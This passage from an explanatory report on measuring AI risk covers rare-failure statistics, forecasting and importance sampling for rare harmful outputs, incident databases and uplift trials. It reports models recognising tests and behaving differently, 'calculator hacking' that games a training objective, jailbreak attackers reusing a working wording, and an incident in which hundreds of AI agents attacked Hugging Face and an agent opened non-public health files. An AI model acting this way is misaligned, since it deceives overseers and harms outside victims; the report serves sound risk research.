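After 10,000 clean tests, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is still possible. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million queries a day would fail 30,000 times a day. To show that it fails less than once a day on average, testers would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of traffic, and they would have to check every answer.

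The limit means that a true rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such test runs. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/n, because to assign a probability to the rate, an analyst also needs some belief about it from before testing began.

Models that pass every test are also hard to compare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a base model and a fine-tuned version that both pass a small set of tests. Both probably fail rarely, but the results don't show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

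### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a computer system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for that failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still expect to wait about 114 years.

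Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair improve a program more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them helps less. In one set of test data, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free tests of the old version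 are weaker evidence about the new one. The same applies when a developer retrains a language model after a bad answer.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives similar calculations for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By 2016, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test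 for them.

Language models are easier to test than cars because developers can run many copies at once and don't need roads. But Butler and Finelli found that fast testing helps most when a system receives few inputs. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the aircraft standard in 16 days. Fast testing helps less with a popular chatbot, because the number of queries it receives in use grows along with its developer's ability to run tests.

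### What prior knowledge can add

Engineers do trust some products that they could never test for long enough, because they know other things about them. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, to work out how much this helps. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

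t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000.

In the simplest version of their model, prior knowledge works like extra hours of clean testing. Suppose an engineer's reasons to trust a program count as much as a million of those hours. Before testing, she would give the program an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. After 1,000 clean hours, she would give it an even chance of running for only 1,001,000. Nearly all of her confidence comes from her prior belief, so that belief needs strong evidence of its own.

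One possible source of evidence is the developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer who started with no opinion. After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 11/12, so the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

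Engineers can also design a structure to withstand far more stress than it will meet in use. This makes sense for a bridge, because one that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50. Software lacks this continuity, and language models seem to have little of it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

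Another approach is to combine safeguards. Showing that a safeguard fails no more than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If two such safeguards failed independently, both would fail at most once in 100 million times. But in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and combining the programs improved reliability much less than independence would imply. One reason is that inputs that are difficult for one program are often difficult for the other.

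### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail test discards information about how likely a model is to fail. A model that always refuses one dangerous request but complies with another once in 1,000 attempts would probably pass a single test on each. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses the highest of these probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

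The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability, *p*, into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. If only one query in *n* scores above ψ, then:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

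They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger values of *n*. In an invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 queries.

| How rare the query is | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

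The number of zeros halves at each step, from eight to four, two and one, as a straight line in ψ implies. Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures. Yet the forecast is that 100,000 queries would include one that produces a failure about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries in deployment. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when users send every query once:

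1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to work.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write queries asking for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the probabilities the tested model assigned to the words in that answer, rather than waiting for the model to produce one. This let them measure very small probabilities. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets, of up to 90,000 queries for the worst-query risk and up to 500,000 for the aggregate risk. The comparison method, called log-normal, fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

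| Quantity forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, and 1.7 means a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, which suggests that a minority were very far off. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal method. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

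A model can give harmful instructions in many ways besides producing one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key word for the substance. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, the experiment used only 100 to 500 answers per query, so it could detect only fairly large probabilities, which are easier to forecast.

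They also tried the method on power-seeking and self-preservation, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of instructions for the model. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the model favour the bad option. The log-normal method did only modestly worse in those cases, with an error of 0.18.

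All these checks involved deployments at most a few thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, since this extends the line only slightly on a logarithmic graph. That is plausible, but the trend could bend beyond the ten points used to fit the line, and nobody has checked it at that scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training AI agents so that a similar line forecasts their worst cases better. The training randomly splits tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment, so it prepares the agent for more tasks of the same kind but not for new kinds.

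### Making failures common on purpose

Wu and Hilton (2024) gave an earlier formulation of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They chose a precisely defined distribution of random inputs and asked how often a small language model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They measured token probabilities by running more than 4 billion inputs, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

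One family of methods was importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts. Testers alter the model so that it gives the same answer once in ten attempts, and ask 1,000 times. They see about 100 harmful answers, but each is 100,000 times more likely under the altered model than under the original, so each counts as only 1/100,000 of an answer. The estimate is (100 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. In general, for *k* samples drawn from an altered distribution *q* instead of the original *p*, the estimate is:

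(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all the samples *x* that are failures

Wu and Hilton altered the inputs rather than the model, but the arithmetic is the same. Their other family of methods, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would combine to produce the rare token. Importance sampling usually did better, and both beat ordinary sampling. They remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling requires finding actual examples of the failure, which may be too hard for some failures.

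More recently, Angell and colleagues studied how a model's answers to a fixed question vary by chance. They put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse such requests, and compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random ones.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one attempt | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
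| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers. At this scale, if it mistook just one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one, those mistakes alone would lead it to flag 63 per cent of the questions. The low figure for Olmo shows that the judge made this mistake much less often on Olmo's answers, but its error rate could differ for other models.

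Angell and colleagues then made each model less safe by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote, and used importance sampling to recover the original probabilities. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that failure rate, 500 direct samples would include no failures 95 per cent of the time.

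Their method needs examples of the failure to start from, which are hard to get when failures are extremely rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a signal that shows when the copy is getting closer to producing it. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. In tests on GPT-2 Small, 95 per cent of the estimates for such events typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

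The main danger is that the altered model produces only some of the possible kinds of failure. If it produces only a kind that makes up a tenth of the original model's failures, the estimate will usually be about ten times too low, and the sample may not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues could rule this out because they studied models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. A developer has no independent way to check the estimate for an agent that might delete a company's database once in a billion runs.

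Other methods leave the model unchanged. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, divide a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened. They found that their method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the best of Wu and Hilton's activation methods could do better because it tended to overestimate, which is the safer error for a catastrophic failure.

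### When use differs from the tests

All of these estimates describe how a model behaves on inputs like those in the test, but developers usually write test prompts or select difficult ones, so the inputs may differ from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to reduce this difference. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would produce them after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

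Among types of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those types, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 per cent. The simulation was less successful at estimating the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It predicted that "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training objective, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, such as the tools available to the model.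 They estimate that without these differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for ordinary misbehaviour, but more than a million conversations are still too few to reveal a one-in-a-billion failure.

The 3/n limit also requires independent tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries and explicitly assumes independence. Suppose testers run 10,000 tests by asking the model 100 questions 100 times each. If the model always fails on some questions and never on others, they have in effect run only 100 tests. Up to 3 per cent of questions could then cause failures, rather than 0.03 per cent.

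Attackers do not choose questions at random. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the simplest case, an attacker who keeps trying. It assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. If the average chance is 1 per cent but most requests almost never succeed, 100 attempts at each might succeed for only 22 per cent of requests (using beta parameters 0.1 and 9.9). If every request had the same 1 per cent chance, the figure would be 63 per cent. But a skilled attacker also learns from each refusal. If only one wording in a billion works, an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt in this way.

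A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Williams and colleagues found far less evaluation awareness in their simulated conversations than in traditional evaluations, and about as much as in real use. This is good evidence that realistic prompts reduce it, though a model might recognise a test without showing it.

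Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 tests without a failure, only 1,000 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, tests of this kind set no upper limit, however many are run. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it estimates how the model behaves in the test situation. Replaying real conversations is the best remedy so far, but they contain few of the situations that worry people most, such as an agent with an opportunity to copy itself to another computer. Testers have to invent those situations, which makes the model more likely to recognise them as tests.

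## What do incident records and controlled trials add?

Several organisations collect reports of situations that arise in real use but are hard for testers to stage. These reports describe real systems and victims, so readers do not have to guess whether a laboratory scenario was realistic. However, the reports were not designed as a sample. In a controlled trial, researchers decide who uses AI and count every attempt, but only for a few tasks and at most a few hundred people.

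### What counts as an incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to admit. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, but they don't rule on whether the allegations are true.

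The database defines near harm narrowly. An event counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The database therefore leaves out most cases in which safeguards worked, so an analyst can't use it to estimate how often they do.

Editors of the AI Incident Database add later articles, lawsuits and official findings about an incident to its existing entry instead of opening a new one. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, its incident numbers had passed 1,600.

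The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger collection with far less human labour. Its monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to determine whether to merge them.

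In early October 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards, about eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. One entry was a conference speech in which the head of SoftBank warned about superintelligent AI, and Atherton and McGregor's rules normally exclude warnings and forecasts. Duplicates also add to the gap. Three entries dated 3 October describe overlapping attacks on South Korean financial firms, and two of them mention the same 146 loan agents whose data leaked. The monitor's rate of growth is also unclear, since its methodology page gives both 10 and 30 new entries a day, which would be about 3,700 or 11,000 a year.

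The AI Incident Tracker, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to label reports from the AI Incident Database by cause, type and severity, so it isn't a third independent count. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That supports using the models to save labour, but the experts' agreement was a low standard to match. If experts disagree about what "severe" means, labelling more incidents won't resolve the disagreement.

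### How incidents can double while the rate halves

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

We can observe only the left-hand side. In the invented figures below, a database records 100 incidents in the first year and 200 in the second. Three different histories could explain the increase.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
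|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if use quadruples and the system improves | 40 million | 50 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, if reporters look harder | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year, if the system gets worse | 10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

If use quadruples and twice as many people get hurt, each use is half as dangerous. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the rate per use, and a government planning compensation needs the total number of people hurt, but an incident count alone provides neither figure.

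Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Aviation can use passenger miles, and according to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Robotaxis have a similar unit. For a chatbot, it isn't obvious whether to count users, conversations or hours of work. The companies that hold those figures would also have to break them down by type of use, because a million requests for recipes are little help in estimating the risk of bad medical advice.

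The OECD charts incidents and hazards as a share of all AI events in the news, and reports that this share has gone down. But more news stories about AI companies' stock prices would also lower the figure, without making anyone safer.

The share of harms that gets recorded can change as much as use does. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 between May and July. The final increase of 36 per cent need not mean that harm rose as much. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that the groupings partly reflect what editors chose to research. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search local coverage and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase.

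Most places have had no such search. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and to miss harms that occur inside private organisations or as ordinary administration. For example, a qualified applicant who never hears back has no way of knowing that the résumé-screening system from earlier sections ranked her fifty-first, so she has nothing to report.

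### One attack or seven hundred

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's August 2026 report gives a total of about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. The AI Incident Database lists the attack as one incident, with many reports attached.

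The right count depends on what is being estimated. For the frequency of attacks, it is one, because the 700 agents took part in the same operation. If a year's records contain one such attack and attacks occur independently, that record is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks a year, using a 95 per cent interval. Entering 700 events instead would give an interval of roughly 650 to 750 a year, which is misleadingly narrow because the calculation treats agents in a joint operation as if each had acted alone. For a defender's workload, the useful figures are the 700 attackers and 17,000 actions.

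Editors have to draw these boundaries case by case. Atherton and McGregor allow a coordinated campaign to be one incident, with further entries for parts of it that have their own victim, date or consequences. Intrusions by Anthropic's models during security evaluations have separate entries in the same database. Tallying these events by developer would therefore give more incidents for Anthropic than for OpenAI, although the OpenAI case alone involved hundreds of agents. The editors' choices are reasonable for looking up what happened, but they don't produce equal units that an analyst can add.

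### Late reports and missing labels

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI failed to detect it for days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and its methodology page warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If an AI's role emerges only on the fifth day, the same attack may therefore enter the data twice, first as an attack by unknown persons and then as an AI incident.

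Incident records can lag events by months or years. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. An estimate of the rate of such events made in August would have left this one out. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added a wrongful arrest that took place in Maryland in June 2021 and allegedly followed a lead from facial recognition software.

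Insurers have a standard correction for late claims that can also be applied to incident reports. Suppose that in past years only 40 per cent of a quarter's incidents had reached the database by the end of that quarter. If the latest quarter ends with 40 recorded incidents, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100. The correction works only if reporting delays stay roughly the same. A new disclosure law could shorten them, and agents that act without their operator's knowledge could lengthen them. The correction also leaves out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

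It is also hard to establish whether AI was involved in an incident and, if so, whose AI it was. A victim of fraud often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the message, and records of crimes and software vulnerabilities seldom say whether anyone used AI. Missing labels make AI-related harm look rarer than it is, while labelling incidents as AI-related on weak evidence makes it look more common. For example, one of the OECD monitor's entries on the South Korean attacks has "AI-Driven" in its title, but the explanation, which a language model wrote, mentions only a "possibility" that the hackers used AI. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from a system's style or market share, and to reclassify or remove an incident if later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved. These rules make individual records more trustworthy, but they can't identify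 cases in which no one looked for AI.

These defects matter less for the first of Kaplan and Garrick's questions, what can happen, because one well-documented case is enough to put a scenario on the list. Before July 2026 an analyst had to argue that hundreds of agents might attack an outside company together, and now she can cite the event. Records also give some idea of severity. Losses from the AI-assisted scams in the same batch of 148 incidents range from about $2,000 in India to nearly $1 million in Canada. Fraud that costs someone $50 rarely makes the news, so the average published loss would be much higher than the typical one. A confirmed total is still useful as a lower limit on the harm. For frequency too, a risk model built from news reports can safely provide little more than a lower limit.

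### Measuring uplift by experiment

A randomised trial avoids several of these problems. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, so the groups should differ only in their access to AI and by chance. The researchers also know how many attempts were made and who had the AI. The difference in success between the groups is a direct estimate of uplift.

In a controlled trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

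This result is less firm than the percentages suggest. With 153 people split almost evenly, they correspond to four successes out of 77 in the AI group and five out of 76 in the control group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. A standard approximation gives the ratio of the two success rates as 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by four-fifths and with AI nearly tripling it.

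Success was so rare that a trial of this size could have detected only a very large effect. Researchers would need about 640 participants, more than four times as many as this trial had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Easier tasks would make smaller effects detectable, but they would be less like anything a serious attacker has to do.

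To get more information from their data, Hong and colleagues combined results from the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance. Even so, it makes a tenfold improvement on a typical task very unlikely for novices using those models.

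The interval is very wide for a risk estimate. Suppose a hypothetical attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year without AI and would cause $10 billion in damage, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose also that AI changes only the attackers' chance of success.

| AI's effect on success at each task | Expected yearly loss if the attack needs one such task | Expected yearly loss if it needs three |
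|---|---|---|
| No effect (1) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Bottom of the interval (0.74) | $7.4 million | $4.1 million |
| Central estimate (1.4) | $14 million | $27 million |
| Top of the interval (2.62) | $26 million | $180 million |

With one task, AI's effect on the expected loss could be anywhere from a $2.6 million reduction to a $16 million increase. With three, the highest estimate is 44 times the lowest. The last column assumes that AI helps equally with all three tasks and that success at one doesn't change the odds of success at the next. The trial showed no sign that AI's benefit compounds across tasks, since the AI group completed the whole sequence slightly less often, but with only nine successes in total it could hardly have detected such an effect.

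A multiplier measured on one task also can't be applied to every other task. If people already succeed half the time, multiplying by 2.62 gives a probability of 131 per cent. A trial also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it measures the chance of success but not how many more people would try. If a chatbot left each novice's chances unchanged but persuaded ten times as many novices to attempt an attack, the risk would rise tenfold, but a trial would show no uplift.

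### Why trials age

The trial used language models from mid-2025, which were more than half a year old when the results appeared. Developers have since released far more capable models. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model, so the best experimental evidence on this question comes from models that a well-informed attacker would no longer choose.

The old result is a plausible lower limit for newer models if the quality of the advice was what held the novices back. If the problem was unsteady hands or contaminated samples, better advice may help little. Developers may also have made newer models more likely to refuse dangerous requests, which would reduce the help a novice gets even as the models' underlying ability rises. Benchmark scores could be used to extrapolate from one model to the next only if they track success in the laboratory, and testing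 that would take another trial.

Cyberattacks are easier to study in one respect, because volunteers can attack a simulated network without a laboratory. But the usual trial compares people who have AI with people who don't, and no human novice directed the 700 agents at Hugging Face. When agents can carry out an operation by themselves, AI adds attackers as well as skill. Trials of such agents would need to compare them with human teams and measure how much supervision they require.

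### A baseline without AI

Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected attacks made without AI to become scarcer, which would make the baseline harder to observe. Missing labels add to the problem. When records aren't labeled to show whether an attack used AI, attacks that did use it get mixed into a baseline that is supposed to exclude them.

In an invented example, fraudsters succeed in 10 per cent of attempts without AI and 15 per cent with it, so the true ratio is 1.5. Investigators record AI use in only a quarter of the cases where it occurred. The analyst compares those recorded cases with all the rest.

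| Share of attempts that use AI | Success in cases labelled as AI | Success in all other cases | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 10.4% | 1.44 |
| 40% | 15% | 11.7% | 1.29 |
| 90% | 15% | 14.4% | 1.04 |

AI helps each fraudster as much in the last row as in the first, but the apparent uplift almost vanishes because most of the supposedly unaided cases in the last row also involve AI. An analyst who tracked this ratio over several years might wrongly conclude that the danger was falling.

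Records from before language models were common avoid this mixing, but they describe older software, older defences and different criminals. Defenders have changed along with attackers. For example, Hugging Face first noticed the July attack through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. A baseline without AI could therefore exclude it from the attackers' side alone or from both sides. Neither version matches the historical record, so an analyst has to say which one she means.

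Trials face the same problem on a smaller scale. Restricting a control group to the internet once kept it from using AI, but search engines now place AI-written answers above their links, and volunteers can secretly use AI on their phones. If 30 per cent of the control group did so in the fraud example, that group's success rate would rise to 11.5 per cent and the measured ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.3. Researchers can supervise volunteers and filter their searches, but they can't restore the old habits of people who have relied on AI for years and may now be worse at working without it than people were before AI.

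One way around this is to compare each new model with a fixed older one instead of with no AI. Volunteers will accept that more readily, and the older model stays the same as long as someone keeps it running. But each comparison measures only the increase over the older model. To estimate the total increase since before language models, an analyst would have to multiply the ratios from successive comparisons, which compounds their errors. Three comparisons, each with the same estimate and interval as the one from Hong and colleagues, would give a combined ratio of about 2.7, with an interval from roughly 0.9 to 8.

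## How far can expert judgement replace missing data?

For some inputs to a risk estimate, there are no usable records and no feasible trials. One example is how many more criminals would take up ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) if a better AI model came out next year. Analysts fill such gaps by asking experts for probabilities and ranges. A structured procedure for doing this is called expert elicitation, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear plants. Jackson and colleagues think AI analysts rely on it partly because existing tests don't measure the inputs to their risk models.

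### From a question to a probability

The organiser first has to find experts, who for AI risks should understand both the relevant field, such as virology, and what current models can do. Few people understand both. The organiser then has to write questions that all the experts will interpret the same way. For example, they can't usefully answer "How likely is an attack to succeed?" until they know who is attacking whom and how long the attackers have.

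Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert first answers alone, giving four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. An expert might give a range of 30 to 60 per cent, a best guess of 40 per cent, and a confidence of 80 per cent. The protocol's designers hold that people judge their own uncertainty better this way than when asked to give a range for a fixed level of confidence.

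Next, the experts see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, they usually do this anonymously and over several rounds, often until the group approaches agreement. IDEA is a modified Delphi procedure with two rounds of estimates. Between rounds, the experts hold a discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree at the end.

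Somebody then has to pool the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.005, 0.3 and 1 per cent. The ordinary average is 0.44 per cent and the median is 0.3 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 0.11 per cent. The choice of formula can therefore change the answer about fourfold. Another option is a mixture, in which a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random and draws a value from that expert's range. Its mean is still the ordinary average, but the full distribution shows how far the experts disagree.

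These methods can give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) proposes weighting experts by their performance on questions whose answers the organiser already knows. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the truth should fall below 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the time. Over 20 questions, about one true answer should therefore fall below her lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above her highest. Cooke measures the departure from this pattern as:

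2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each interval, and *p* is the share that should have. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1. An expert whose ranges miss eight of 20 true answers, four on each side, scores about 0.006 if the other answers split evenly. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are. Even if the second expert's ranges were twice as informative as the first's, she would get about 1 per cent of the combined weight. The method is hard to apply to AI because few questions about AI-assisted attacks have known answers yet.

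### Two groups, two answers

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has used deceptive emails to get into a large company's systems and must now create and install malware. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25 per cent of the time without a language model, a figure from professional forecasters. They then asked how likely the group would be to succeed with a model that could solve a given exercise from the hacking benchmark Cybench, but nothing harder. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise, a rough measure of difficulty.

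Seven of the 20 invited experts answered every question in the two-hour workshop, but the researchers dropped answers from two of the seven who had misread the question. The experts worked in two groups. For each exercise, they had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The averages below use the final answers of the five experts who had no answers dropped, three in group A and two in group B.

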